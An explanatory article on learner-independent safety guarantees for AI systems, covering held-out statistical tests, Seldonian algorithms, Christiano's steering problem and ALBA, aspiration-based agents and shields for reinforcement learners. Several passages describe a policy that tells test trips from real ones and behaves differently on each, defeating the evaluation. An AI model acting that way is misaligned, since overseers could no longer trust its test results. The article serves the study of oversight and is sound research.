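# Provable AI safety mechanisms that do not depend on the learning algorithm

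## What it means for a guarantee to hold for any learner

A learner-independent safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that an AI system stays within a stated limit, and the proof does not rely on how the machine-learning part of the system works. The same theorem covers a lookup table, a neural network and a method that nobody has invented yet. The proof is about the safety mechanism, a fixed, designed part of the system that limits or shapes what the learned part can cause. Similarly, a speed limiter keeps a lorry below a set speed whoever is driving, and engineers can certify it without modelling how drivers behave.

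Control engineers, statisticians and computer-security researchers have all built mechanisms of this sort, largely in separate vocabularies, so the terms need fixing first.

### The terms

In a motorised cart that delivers meal trays in a hospital, the *learner* is the machine-learning algorithm together with whatever it has learned so far, such as a neural network trained on 5,000 past trips. The learner produces a *policy*, a rule that uses what the cart's sensors have observed to give the next action or the probabilities of the possible actions. A very simple policy is "Stop if anyone is within two metres, otherwise drive on."

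Reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards, usually describes a task as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP has states (where the cart is, how full its battery is), actions (drive, turn, stop), and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. It also has a reward r(s, a), say one point for each tray delivered, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The expected discounted reward of a policy π is

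J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

With γ = 0.9, a tray delivered now is worth 1 point and one delivered ten steps later is worth about 0.35. Reinforcement learning looks for a policy with a high J. J does not limit the number of spilled trays unless r includes a penalty for spills, and even then enough deliveries can make up for them.

The limit therefore needs its own statement, the *safety specification*, which defines precisely which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable, such as "at most 10% of trips end with a spilled tray". A *world model* is a mathematical or learned description of how actions change the world, such as a formula for how far the cart rolls after braking on a dry floor. The *interface* is the set of inputs and outputs connecting the safety mechanism to the learner. If the learner can only send a requested speed to a brake controller, and only the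 brake controller is wired to the wheels, the requested speed is the learner's only output.

### The form of the claim

Write L for a learner and M(L) for the complete system, with the mechanism M built around L. Let P be the property that the designer wants and A the list of assumptions. A learner-independent guarantee then reads:

for every learner L in the class 𝓛, if A holds, then M(L) satisfies P.

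For the brake controller, 𝓛 contains everything that can output a requested speed, including a random number generator and a learner trained to spill as much soup as possible. P might be "the cart never exceeds 1.5 metres per second", and A would include working brakes and an accurate speed sensor.

A guarantee gets weaker if it covers a smaller class of learners. A theorem about linear models, for example, does not apply to a cart that uses a neural network. The guarantee also gets weaker if the property P changes from "never" to "with probability at least 95%", or if the set of assumptions A grows. If "the floor is dry" is added to A, the theorem no longer covers wet floors. Weaker guarantees are legitimate and often the only ones anybody can prove, but two products labelled "provably safe" may differ in all three respects.

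Strengthening one part of a guarantee can also weaken another. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, sorts methods into those with soft constraints and no formal guarantee, those with probabilistic guarantees, and those with hard guarantees that hold during both training and use. The hard guarantees need a "conformant" world model, one whose predictions cover everything the real system can do that matters for safety. So P becomes stronger, but A becomes longer. According to the survey, the hard methods do not apply where no such model exists.

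The phrase "proved safe" also covers results about different kinds of objects. Some proofs concern one trained network with its weights frozen. A typical proof shows that changing an image by less than a certain amount cannot change the network's label for it. Such a proof may be very informative about that network, but it no longer applies once someone retrains the network. These proofs are also hard to obtain. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) finds that the formal methods for certifying this kind of robustness cover only narrow classes of attack and do not scale to large, deep networks, so engineers have to rely on testing.

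Other proofs show that a particular training algorithm approaches the desired behaviour as training goes on. Krasowski and colleagues cite reinforcement-learning algorithms whose policy provably converges to the one that best satisfies a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen always, eventually or in a given order. Convergence describes only where training ends up, so the cart may still spill many trays during training. A different training algorithm would also need a new proof.

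A proof about a wrapper assumes nothing about the weights or the training method. It refers to the learner L only through the interface, so only this kind of theorem has the form "for every L". But it usually guarantees less. For example, the brake controller keeps the cart slow but does not help get the right meal to the right ward.

### A test on held-out data

The simplest wrapper is a statistical test run between training and use. The learner can train on any data and outputs one finished policy. The mechanism then runs that policy on 1,000 fresh trips that the learner has had no access to, counts the spills, and releases the policy only if the count is low enough. Otherwise the cart keeps its old policy.

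How low is low enough? Let p be the policy's true spill rate and p̂ the rate in m test trips. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, bounds the chance that the test flatters the policy by t or more:

Pr(p − p̂ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2mt²)

The derivation is short, and it shows where the learner drops out. Let Xᵢ be 1 if trip i ends in a spill and 0 if it does not. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity reaches c with probability at most its mean divided by c) gives

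Pr(p − p̂ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−smt) · E[ exp( s Σ(p − Xᵢ) ) ]

Because the trips are independent, the expectation splits into a product of m factors. Each Xᵢ lies between 0 and 1, so each factor is at most exp(s²/8). The right-hand side is therefore at most exp(−smt + ms²/8), and choosing s = 4t turns this into exp(−2mt²). The argument uses only independence and bounded outcomes, so the bound does not depend on the number of weights in the network, the training method or the learner's objective.

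Now set exp(−2mt²) equal to the error that the designer will tolerate, δ, and solve for the margin:

t = sqrt( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

With 1,000 trips and δ = 0.05, the margin is sqrt(ln(20)/2000), about 0.039. To pass with a limit of 10%, a policy can have at most 61 spills, an observed rate of 6.1%.

Suppose the policy is bad, with p above 0.10. It can pass only if p̂ falls below p by more than 0.039, which happens with probability at most 5%. This bound holds for each policy the learner could have picked, and the test trips are independent of the pick, so the bound holds for the policy it did pick, whether it picked cleverly, at random or adversarially. In the general form, 𝓛 is the class of all learners that output a fixed policy without access to the test trips, and P is the property that the mechanism releases a bad policy with probability at most 5%. A is the assumption that the trips are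 independent, that they resemble the trips in later use, and that the spill count is correct.

The theorem's 5% limits only how often a bad policy gets through. It does not mean that a released policy has a 95% chance of being good. If a learner produces only bad policies, every policy that gets through is bad.

The test can also reject policies that meet the specification. One with a true spill rate of 5% passes about 95 times in 100, but one with a true rate of 8% passes fewer than 2 times in 100. A policy just over the 10% limit passes less than once in 10,000 tests, far below the permitted 5%. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every distribution of bounded outcomes, so it tends to give a wider margin than any particular distribution needs. Halving the margin takes four times as many trips.

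Reusing the test data breaks the argument. Suppose an engineer runs 100 policies on the same 1,000 trips and releases the best of those that pass. Each bad policy may have up to a 5% chance of passing, so across 100 of them the theorem no longer limits the chance that at least one passes. A learner with access to the recorded test conditions could produce a policy that behaves perfectly in exactly those conditions and badly everywhere else. The same problem arises less obviously when an engineer retrains a rejected policy and tests it on the old trips again.

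If the list of candidates is finite and fixed in advance, testing each of the 100 policies at δ = 0.05/100 brings the chance that any bad one passes back to at most 5%. The margin rises to sqrt(ln(2000)/2000), about 0.062, so a policy now needs an observed rate of about 3.8% or less to pass. Another remedy is to use the old trips only to choose one policy, and then to test that policy on fresh trips.

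No such correction can make up for a change in conditions after the test. The National Academies list three causes of "distribution shift", the mismatch between the data used in development and the data met in use: gaps in the coverage of the data, simulators that differ from reality, and rare cases that become common. Their example of a shifting mix of cases is a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital and then installed in a hospital for veterans or rural people. Suppose the cart's policy spills on 2% of trips over dry floors and 30% of trips over wet ones. If a tenth of the test trips are on wet floors, the overall rate is 4.8% and the policy will usually pass. In a wing where half the floors are wet, the same policy spills on 16% of trips. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to that wing because its assumptions don't hold there. A policy that can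 distinguish test trips from real ones, and acts differently on each, creates the same mismatch even if the floors don't change.

### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*, 2019), turned the held-out test into a general framework. Machine learning ordinarily searches for a solution θ, such as a set of network weights or a policy, that scores highest on some objective. The framework puts the safety requirement on the algorithm that produces the solution. An algorithm a takes in data D and outputs a solution a(D). The user supplies a function g that measures undesirable behaviour, scaled so that g(θ) ≤ 0 means acceptable, and a tolerated failure probability δ. The algorithm is *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, if

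Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

For the cart, g(θ) would be the spill rate of θ minus 0.10. The data are the only source of randomness in the formula, so if one ran the algorithm on a great many independent data sets, it would output an unacceptable solution in at most a fraction δ of the runs. Thomas and colleagues show that if the algorithm may instead choose freely among all solutions that the data suggest are safe, each at confidence 1 − δ, it can fail with probability as high as min{1, δ|Θ|}, where |Θ| is the number of possible solutions (100 in the engineer's case).

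*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) argues that the guarantee must be probabilistic because, in general, no one can guarantee that undesirable behaviour will never occur. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a web page that explains the framework to non-specialists, adds that an algorithm required to be certain would be unable to act.

A Seldonian algorithm may also return "No Solution Found", which counts as acceptable. This makes sense when a policy that people already assume to be safe can stay in use. It helps little when the system must do something new and has no safe default. An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" satisfies the definition but is useless, so the designer must still look for one that often returns solutions.

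The regression algorithms in the *Science* paper split the data in two. Candidate selection, which acts as the learner, uses 20% of the data to choose a single solution that predicts well and looks likely to pass the safety test. The safety test uses the other 80% to compute an upper bound on g for that solution, and the algorithm returns the solution only if the bound is at or below zero. Candidate selection can be as crude or sophisticated as the designer wishes, because the safety test enforces the limit on any candidate. A poor candidate makes the algorithm less useful because it leads to "No Solution Found" more often.

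Guarantees based on Hoeffding's inequality can require very large amounts of data. In a synthetic example about job applicants, Thomas and colleagues required that the average prediction error for two groups differ by at most 0.1, with δ = 0.05. The Hoeffding version needed around 300,000 applicants before it returned a solution more often than not, while a version with Student's t-test needed around 10,000. The t-test gives tighter bounds because it assumes that the average it uses follows a normal distribution, which is nearly true for large samples but seldom exactly true. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such "reasonable but false assumptions" *quasi-Seldonian*. In the general form, these algorithms need less data because they include more assumptions in A, and the 5% becomes approximate. The paper's two best-known experiments, on student grades and on insulin, both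 use quasi-Seldonian algorithms.

The first experiment used records of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict each student's grade point average over three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4, from nine entrance-exam scores. Three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) predicted too high for men and too low for women on average. The mean errors for the two groups differed by 0.28, 0.27 and 0.27 points, respectively. The quasi-Seldonian versions had to keep this gap within 0.05 with a failure probability of 5%. Their measured gaps were 0.03 or less, though their predictions were slightly less accurate overall. Adding a penalty for the gap to the ordinary training objective worked only with a well-chosen weight. The gap was 0.26 at a weight of 0.1 and 0.04 at a weight of 1. Users would have to find the right weight by further analysis, whereas they can set the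 quasi-Seldonian limit directly in grade points.

A follow-up changed the task to predicting whether a student's average would reach 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. The team ran 250 trials at each size of training set. The failure rates of the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian classifiers stayed below 5% throughout, while Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, two methods designed for fairness, each exceeded that limit under at least one definition. But with small training sets, the Seldonian classifiers sometimes lost accuracy or returned nothing.

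The insulin experiment involved a sequence of decisions for a simulated patient. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals, and a simple formula with two personal settings computes the dose from current blood sugar and the carbohydrates in the meal. Too large a dose causes low blood sugar, which can kill. The researchers used a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for pre-clinical animal trials. They assumed a physician had proposed a range for each setting, and let the algorithm choose among 27 narrower ranges. The specification required that the new choice not increase the prevalence of low blood sugar for this patient, with δ = 0.05.

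The algorithm used days already recorded to estimate how each candidate would perform, without first running it on the patient. It gave more weight to days whose settings the candidate would have been likely to use. This technique, called importance sampling, adds the assumption that the recorded days include settings of the kind the candidate would use. With only 27 candidates, the algorithm could test all of them on the same records and make each test stricter, as in the repair for the 100 cart policies, instead of splitting its data.

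Over 200 trials, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never chose settings that increased low blood sugar. It began to return new settings after about one month of data and always did so after about five months. A comparison algorithm without the safety test often increased low blood sugar when data were scarce, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The comparison algorithm became safe in at least 95% of trials at roughly 75 days of data, about when the quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to return solutions frequently, so the test added little delay for this patient.

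The user remains responsible for the specification, and Thomas and colleagues say that the framework does not prevent undesirable behaviour the user never considered. For example, the new settings for their patient reduced low blood sugar but often increased the time with high blood sugar, which the specification did not limit. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a limit on high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" on every trial. This was correct, because each of the 27 candidates either broke the new limit or did worse on the overall objective than the settings already in use.

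## The argument for leaving the learning algorithm open

The case for leaving the learner open, instead of choosing one network and proving what one can about it, rests on four premises:

1. Nobody knows which learner will run AGI-level systems, meaning systems that match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks.
2. Designers can state some safety properties through inputs and outputs alone.
3. A proof that never uses the learner's internals survives a change of learner.
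4. Later systems will offer the interface that the proof needs.

If all four are true, researchers can prove theorems now that will still apply to AGI-level systems. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), has made important arguments both for and against this view.

### Predicting the learner

The learners used in reinforcement learning have already changed more than once. Early methods kept a table with one number for each pair of state and action. A table is useless for a cart with a camera, because even 100 × 100 pixels, each black or white, can form 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different images. During the 2010s researchers replaced the table with deep neural networks, which can respond sensibly to images that never appeared in training. Many later agents run on language models, networks that developers first train to predict text and then adapt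 to follow instructions.

Some proofs no longer applied after these changes. The standard convergence proof for tabular Q-learning relies on each update changing only one table entry. An update to a neural network changes its output for many states, so the proof does not apply when a network replaces the table.

Forecasts of which learning method will come next have a mixed record. In 2016 Christiano argued that if people built superhuman AI without any fundamentally new ideas, they would most likely train it by reinforcement learning. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, assumed instead that developers would first train one large network on broad data without human labels, and then fine-tune it by reinforcement learning with a reward function learned from human feedback. Christiano's forecast was therefore right about only the second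 stage.

AI systems also help design their successors, which makes forecasting harder still. Ngo and colleagues list machine-learning systems that speed up programming and help develop new architectures, algorithms, training data and chips. They expect this effect to grow if models reach human or superhuman performance in critical fields.

Even so, not knowing the learning algorithm may matter less than it seems. Christiano used the term *prosaic AGI* for a system that can replicate human behaviour without any new insight into how intelligence works. He put the chance of building one above 10%, and recommended that alignment researchers work mainly on this case because they already have concrete methods to study. Even if AGI needed new insights, he expected it to reuse many current techniques.

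He also gave a bound on how much researchers could gain by knowing the details in advance. Suppose each possible learner needs a completely different safety method, and the most likely learner has probability p. If researchers work only on that learner, their work has probability p of applying, so knowing the right learner in advance would speed them up by a factor of at most 1/p. With p = 0.25, that factor is four, which is not much of a reason to avoid concrete methods.

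The bound is about research effort, but an operator has a different problem. A hospital that replaces its cart's network four times a year needs either four new proofs a year or one proof that covers every replacement. It would need these even with perfect forecasts. Christiano's position is also closer to learner-independence than the word "prosaic" suggests, since he wanted an approach that would work for any setting of the unknown details.

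### Describing good behaviour from outside

Christiano's *steering problem*, from 2014, is to write a program that uses black-box access to human-level cognitive abilities to be as useful as a well-motivated human with those abilities. The programmer can send inputs and read outputs without relying on what happens inside. The problem is an attempt to specify the usefulness of a good assistant through outputs alone. A speed limit is easy to state this way, but usefulness is much vaguer.

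The full text of *The steering problem*, on Arbital (a former website of explanatory articles), measures abilities against those of an imaginary person called Hugh. Each ability comes with a contract. A question-answerer receives a statement and outputs a probability, and it is "Hugh-level" if its judgements are never predictably worse than Hugh's. A reinforcement learner is Hugh-level if, after any sequence of observations, its expected performance from then on is as good as his. Christiano concedes that real research produces messier abilities, and he uses contracts so that work can start before those abilities exist.

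To define "as useful as", let H be a black box that simulates Hugh or consults him remotely. A program P is as useful as Hugh for a goal X if

for every project that achieves X using H, there is an efficient way to turn it into a project that achieves X using P, at little extra cost.

Cost here includes time, computation, other resources, human labour and side effects. Suppose a conference uses eight copies of H to assess submissions and two to book rooms. The organisers replace them with ten copies of P and the conference goes just as well, but only because staff check every decision. P fails the definition because of this extra labour. It would also fail if it ran the conference without supervision but sold the attendees' details to advertisers, provided this counts as a significant side effect.

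The definition does not refer to P's internals, so it applies to any learner. But nobody could use it as a safety specification in its present form, because it ranges over every possible project and does not specify which side effects are significant. Arbital's text also generalizes from usefulness for one goal to usefulness in general only informally, by considering the tasks that people care about most. The premise is that *some* properties fit this form, and speed limits and spill rates clearly do. The task is much harder when the property is "does what a helpful person would do", as the steering problem shows.

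The same text gives a reason for leaving the learner open that does not depend on forecasts. It describes a hypothetical box that can run any algorithm in a single step. The box would be Hugh-level at every precisely stated task, yet Christiano did not see how to solve the steering problem with it. If the difficulty remains even with unlimited computation, better learners alone will not remove it.

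In Arbital's *The state of the steering problem*, Christiano raises the concern that all his own candidate solutions treat human judgement as a black box. They define the right behaviour by what people would do or say under suitable conditions, without modelling why. An AI built this way might "know" that people are making a mistake, "yet still not care". Suppose a nurse approves a route because she thinks a corridor is open, but the cart's learner has sensor data showing that workmen have closed it. If the specification is "take approved routes", the cart satisfies it by driving to the closed corridor.

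A white-box method would instead examine the process behind a human judgement and work out where it went wrong. Christiano finds this more appealing in principle, but he could not say what algorithm would do it, even with a perfect model of a person and unlimited time to think. His doubt applies to specifications built on human approval, not to a fixed speed limit.

### Changing the learner without losing the proof

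A proof that covers every learner in a class also covers any new learner in that class. The problem is that some of the proof's assumptions may themselves describe the learner. For example, the contract for a Hugh-level box excludes any learner that performs worse than Hugh.

Performance contracts also allow rare disasters. A common one uses *regret*, the gap between a fixed comparison policy's total payoff and the learner's. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 per trip, and the comparison policy earns 0.9 on each of 10,000 trips, or 9,000 in all. A learner with a regret of 100 earns 8,900. It could match the comparison policy on most trips and earn nothing on 111 of them. If a spilled bowl and a fall down the stairs both score 0, they add the same amount to regret. Arbital's text acknowledges the problem. Its candidate solutions assume that the learner's errors are very small or come mostly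 at the start, or that no small set of decisions is "make or break". It also warns that failures might be correlated across many AI systems.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, uses regret to define a wide class of learners. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* quotes a discussion in which the claim is made that any reasonable reinforcement-learning algorithm has a Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit. *Bayesian* regret averages the gap over possible environments, weighted by how likely each one is beforehand. According to the same discussion, deep reinforcement learning satisfies such bounds too, although researchers cannot yet describe them fully. If that is right, theorems about the class would cover neural networks without describing their weights. But until someone can fully describe these bounds, nobody can check whether a particular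 network satisfies the bound that a theorem assumes.

Ngo and colleagues make a related complaint that most earlier writing on AI risk used abstract concepts, particularly from classical AI, without grounding them in modern machine learning. They are discussing the argument that AGI would be hard to align, but the complaint also applies to safety theorems, because somebody has to check their assumptions against real systems. They also argue that capable networks will learn facts about their own situation, including how people train them and which interface they are using. When they tested a version of GPT-4 on such facts, it answered 85% of the questions correctly. This knowledge could help a policy tell test trips from real ones, which would break an assumption of the cart's held-out test.

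A defender can reply that the theorem is still valid and that the study of real networks has identified an assumption that designers need to make sure holds. Ngo and colleagues also give some support to mechanisms built around the learner, because they describe current neural networks as effectively black boxes whose behaviour nobody can formally verify.

Christiano's later proposal, ALBA, makes the learner an explicit input. The goal in *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017), a set of slides, is to start from an existing kind of AI and produce an aligned counterpart that is nearly as efficient. Both properties should persist as the underlying technology improves. But the slides describe this as a "different problem for each possible AI", and ALBA addresses only model-free reinforcement learning, in which the learner does not build an explicit world model.

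Let H be a human expert and L the learning algorithm. ALBA then repeats two steps:

B₀ = H

Aₙ₊₁ = the agent that L produces when Bₙ trains it

Bₙ₊₁ = Aₙ₊₁ and the human working together, with more time to think

The expert first trains a weak agent through demonstrations or feedback. Working together and thinking for longer, the expert and the agent should then make better decisions than the agent alone, so they can train a stronger agent. A programmer who obtains a better learning algorithm L can insert it without redesigning this training loop.

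The safety argument is an induction. It requires that if Bₙ is aligned, training produces an aligned Aₙ₊₁, and that adding the human and more time keeps the combination aligned. Neither step has been proved, and Christiano named the resulting function "hopefully_aligned_agent" in his sample code. Small chances of failure would also accumulate. If each round preserved alignment with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, the chance of alignment lasting twenty rounds would be 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

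The post *ALBA* questions whether the induction makes sense, because "aligned" may have no meaning separate from how capable the agent is. A reward function may match human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones that people can think up. But a more capable agent can bring about circumstances that nobody considered, where the earlier match is no evidence of alignment.

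*Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda* adds that ALBA covers only systems whose power comes from learning, not those that rely on search or logic or are built by copying the organisation of the brain. The post also argues that ALBA is hard to analyse formally, because the analysis would have to model humans as reasoners with limited computing power. Christiano replied that learning is the dominant component of powerful AI and poses the harder safety problem. He did not expect a formal argument, and aimed for one that combines plausible empirical assumptions with very good evidence for them. ALBA thus leaves the choice of learning algorithm open within one family of methods, but offers no guarantee that holds regardless of the algorithm.

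ALBA also needs more access to the system than the steering problem does. A commenter on the abridged 2018 version of *The Steering Problem* noted that Christiano's later work is about training a system from the ground up, whereas the steering problem begins with a system that already has human-level abilities. The owner of a finished black box would have to retrain it to apply ALBA.

### Whether later systems will offer the interface

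Some interfaces require very little of the learning algorithm. Arbital's *Problem*, another of Christiano's texts, considers *episodic* reinforcement learning, in which the learner receives a reward in each of a series of separate episodes. For the cart, each trip would be an episode. Christiano argues that any algorithm that performs well across many real environments could also perform well at such a task. Anyone who can build powerful AI can probably use it as an episodic learner, so the interface is "almost a non-assumption".

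The one optimistic requirement is that the learner maximise its reward in each episode independently, without giving up reward on today's trip to gain more tomorrow. Christiano suggests that in many settings a crude measure, such as resetting the learner between episodes, would be enough. This interface is also the hardest to build on. Arbital's overview calls Christiano's solution for a question-answering system "reasonable" but hard to test. He has "little idea" whether his solution for a reinforcement learner would work, but he thinks that if it did, it would carry over to essentially any other reasonable interface.

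Other designs need more from the learner. Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have developed *aspiration-based* agents, which receive a goal as a constraint ("bring home 21 apples on average") and do not maximise anything about the state of the world. Heitzig's group doubts that anyone can write down an objective that is safe to maximise. People have never agreed on a complete set of values, and an objective that captured one might be so complex that no one could verify that a system follows it.

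For this reason they hold that people must hard-code the core decision algorithm and confine learning to a separate world model. A rule that emerged from training might turn out to maximise something, whereas people know the principles of a hard-coded rule in advance and can verify, or ideally prove, its properties. The team first tried modifying reinforcement-learning algorithms, but kept hitting problems that came more from the learning than from the policies they wanted to study. They now assume a fixed, good world model and leave learning for later.

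One of their examples is a household robot that shops for apples. A bus gets it to the market in time with probability 2/3, and there it can buy three apples or six. If it takes the bus, its lowest possible average is 2/3 × 3 = 2 apples and its highest is 2/3 × 6 = 4. Suppose the target is 2.5, a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the robot reaches the market, it sets a new target of 3.75, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6. It meets this by buying six apples with probability 1/4 and three with probability 3/4. The overall average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5, as required.

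The general proof repeats this step. Let V_min(s) and V_max(s) be the lowest and highest expected totals achievable from state s, and let Q_min(s, a) and Q_max(s, a) be the same after action a in state s. Let λ be the relative position of the target between Q_min and Q_max (1/4 for the bus), and δ the change in the total during the step. Then

Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ δ + V_min(s′) + λ(V_max(s′) − V_min(s′)) ] = Q_min(s, a) + λ(Q_max(s, a) − Q_min(s, a))

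where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The right-hand side is the target, by the choice of λ. Working backwards from the end of the task, Heitzig and colleagues show that the expected total equals the original target whenever that target was achievable and the world model's probabilities are correct.

The learner affects this result only through P, so the probabilities could come from a table or a neural network. But they must be correct. If the bus actually arrives in time on only half of all days, the same robot brings home 1.875 apples on average. An agent can also reach its target without being safe. The team notes that an agent with a target for the global temperature could meet it on average by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. They therefore add separate safety criteria, such as how much the agent changes its environment.

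A system trained end to end may have no separate world model to connect to such an algorithm. Ngo and colleagues describe PlaNet, an agent that does have one. It uses separate learned models to represent the current state, predict the next state and estimate the reward, and it chooses actions by comparing the predicted results of many possible action sequences. They argue that a single network without these parts could also learn to plan, with its predictions and goals implicit in its weights and activations. They consider it an important open question how much existing networks do this. A speed limiter would work with either kind of system, but the apple robot's algorithm and Koen Holtman's safety layer both need a separate learned world model.

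Heitzig and colleagues accept that their approach rules out a single large network that acts as the policy, and they note that some leading figures in AI favour modular designs. A developer could also train a network only to predict and let the hard-coded algorithm choose every action, which would restore the interface even if the network's internals remained opaque. For these designs, the premise about interfaces holds only if developers choose to satisfy it.

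*A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* conjectures that cutting-edge AI will need cutting-edge algorithms, training objectives and data all at once. If so, a developer who accepts only networks trained to predict may get a less capable system. This matters for safety because, according to Christiano's slides, if aligned systems are less efficient than the alternatives, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment, and unaligned AI gains influence.

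## Filtering the actions of a reinforcement learner

The held-out test for the hospital cart checks a finished policy, so it cannot prevent accidents during training. A reinforcement learner that controls a real vehicle may crash it many times before training ends. A *shield* is a filter between the learner and the world that checks every action from the first training step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a shield automatically from a safety specification and a rough model of the environment.

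### Building a shield

Suppose a vehicle is d units from a wall and moving at speed v. At each step it picks a new nonnegative speed v′ within 1 of v, then moves v′ units. It crashes if it moves farther than the distance left.

A filter that checked only the next move would fail here. At d = 10 and v = 4, it would let the vehicle accelerate to 5, because a move of 5 units does not reach the wall. But even with full braking from then on, the vehicle would need 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 units for its first three moves, so it would crash on the third. A shield has to block the acceleration while there is still room to stop.

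Its designer begins by writing the specification in linear temporal logic, in which G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". For the vehicle, G(d ≥ 0) is enough. Alshiekh and colleagues also use a hot-water tank whose valve must not wear out, so the valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. With one step per second, half of that rule is

G( (open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close) )

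Shields can enforce only *safety properties*, whose violations always show up after finitely many steps. An example is the rule that if a valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must also be closed at the two steps after that. "The vehicle eventually reaches the depot" is not a safety property, because however late the vehicle is, it might still arrive. Software translates the formula for a safety property into an automaton, a finite machine that tracks events and enters an error state when they violate the property.

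The designer also needs a coarse model of the environment, called an *abstraction*. It must allow everything the real environment can do, but it may allow more. In the tank's abstraction, an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The abstraction leaves out probabilities and the heater's energy use, which the learner has to discover.

The automaton and the abstraction together define a *safety game* between the system, which chooses actions, and the environment, which can make any move the abstraction allows. The system wins if it never enters an error state. An algorithm finds the *winning region* W, the set of states from which the system can win whatever the environment does. It starts with all non-error states, removes every state from which the system cannot guarantee staying in the remaining set, and repeats until nothing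 changes.

For the vehicle at speed 4, the first pass removes all distances below 3, because the slowest possible next move is 3 units. The second pass removes distances below 3 + 2 = 5, and the third removes those below 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Later passes remove nothing more. For a general speed v the result is

W = { (d, v) : d ≥ v(v − 1)/2 }

Finally, the shield blocks exactly the actions that could lead out of W. Picking v′ takes the vehicle to the state (d − v′, v′), which lies in W when d − v′ ≥ v′(v′ − 1)/2, or equivalently when

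d ≥ v′(v′ + 1)/2

The right-hand side is also the stopping distance v′ + (v′ − 1) + … + 1. At d = 10 and v = 4, the vehicle may keep its speed, because 4 × 5/2 = 10, but may not accelerate to 5, because 5 × 6/2 = 15. If it keeps speed 4, it arrives at d = 6, where the shield allows only v′ = 3. It must then brake at every step, and stops exactly at the wall.

The tank's shield accounts for later steps in the same way. It prevents the learner from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the level must stay below 100. The game for the tank has 602 states, and computing its shield took less than a second.

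### Why the proof never mentions the learner

The correctness proof is an induction over time steps. If the current state is in W, then by the definition of W at least one action keeps the state in W whatever the environment does, so the shield never has to block every action. The shield allows only actions that keep the state in W, so the next state is also in W. Because W contains no error states, a system that starts in W never violates the specification.

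In this argument, the learner is only the source of the proposed action. In the general form of a learner-independent guarantee, the class 𝓛 contains anything that can propose an action, and the property P is that the specification holds at every step, during training and afterwards. The assumptions A are that the system starts in W, the shield receives correct information about the state, the system carries out the action the shield passes on, and the abstraction covers everything the environment does.

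Alshiekh and colleagues build the assumption that the abstraction is correct into the game. If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the game moves to a "paradise state", from which the system wins by definition. The algorithm therefore does not account for such events, and the theorem gives no guarantee after one occurs.

The shield also provably blocks as little as possible. For every blocked action, there is some environment that fits both the abstraction and the history so far in which the action would lead to a violation with non-zero probability, whatever the learner did later. The real environment may be safer, though. If the tank's inflow never exceeds 1 litre per second in practice, the limit of 93 litres is stricter than necessary, and the learner cannot relax it by gaining experience.

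### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A *preemptive* shield gives the learner a list of safe actions at each step, and the learner picks one. At d = 10 and speed 4, the list is {3, 4}. A *post-posed* shield waits for the learner to choose an action and replaces that action only if it is unsafe. This second design works with a policy that has finished training, and the policy does not have to accept a changing list of actions. The learner can also rank several actions, and the shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

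When the learner selects speed 5 and a post-posed shield changes it to speed 4, the designer must decide how to reward the original selection. The designer can penalize it or give it the reward that speed 4 earned. Neither option guarantees that the final policy will stop selecting unsafe actions, and the second does not discourage them. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training.

Whether the learner still finds a good policy is a separate question. Let T(s, a, s′) be the probability of moving from state s to s′ after action a, and let ρ(b | s) be the probability that the shield substitutes the safe action b. The learner then faces an MDP with the transition probabilities

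T′(s, a, s′) = T(s, a, s′) if a is safe in s, and otherwise Σ ρ(b | s) · T(s, b, s′)

where the sum runs over the safe actions b. An unsafe action has become an ordinary action with different consequences. Any algorithm that provably converges on ordinary MDPs therefore converges on this one too, provided that ρ does not change over time and that the learner's input includes the shield's internal state. The tank shows why the internal state matters. At a level of 50 litres, "close" has one effect if the valve opened one second ago and another if it opened ten seconds ago, so a learner that receives only the level would find the results inconsistent.

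The convergence result, unlike the safety result, depends on the learner. An algorithm with no convergence proof does not gain one from a shield.

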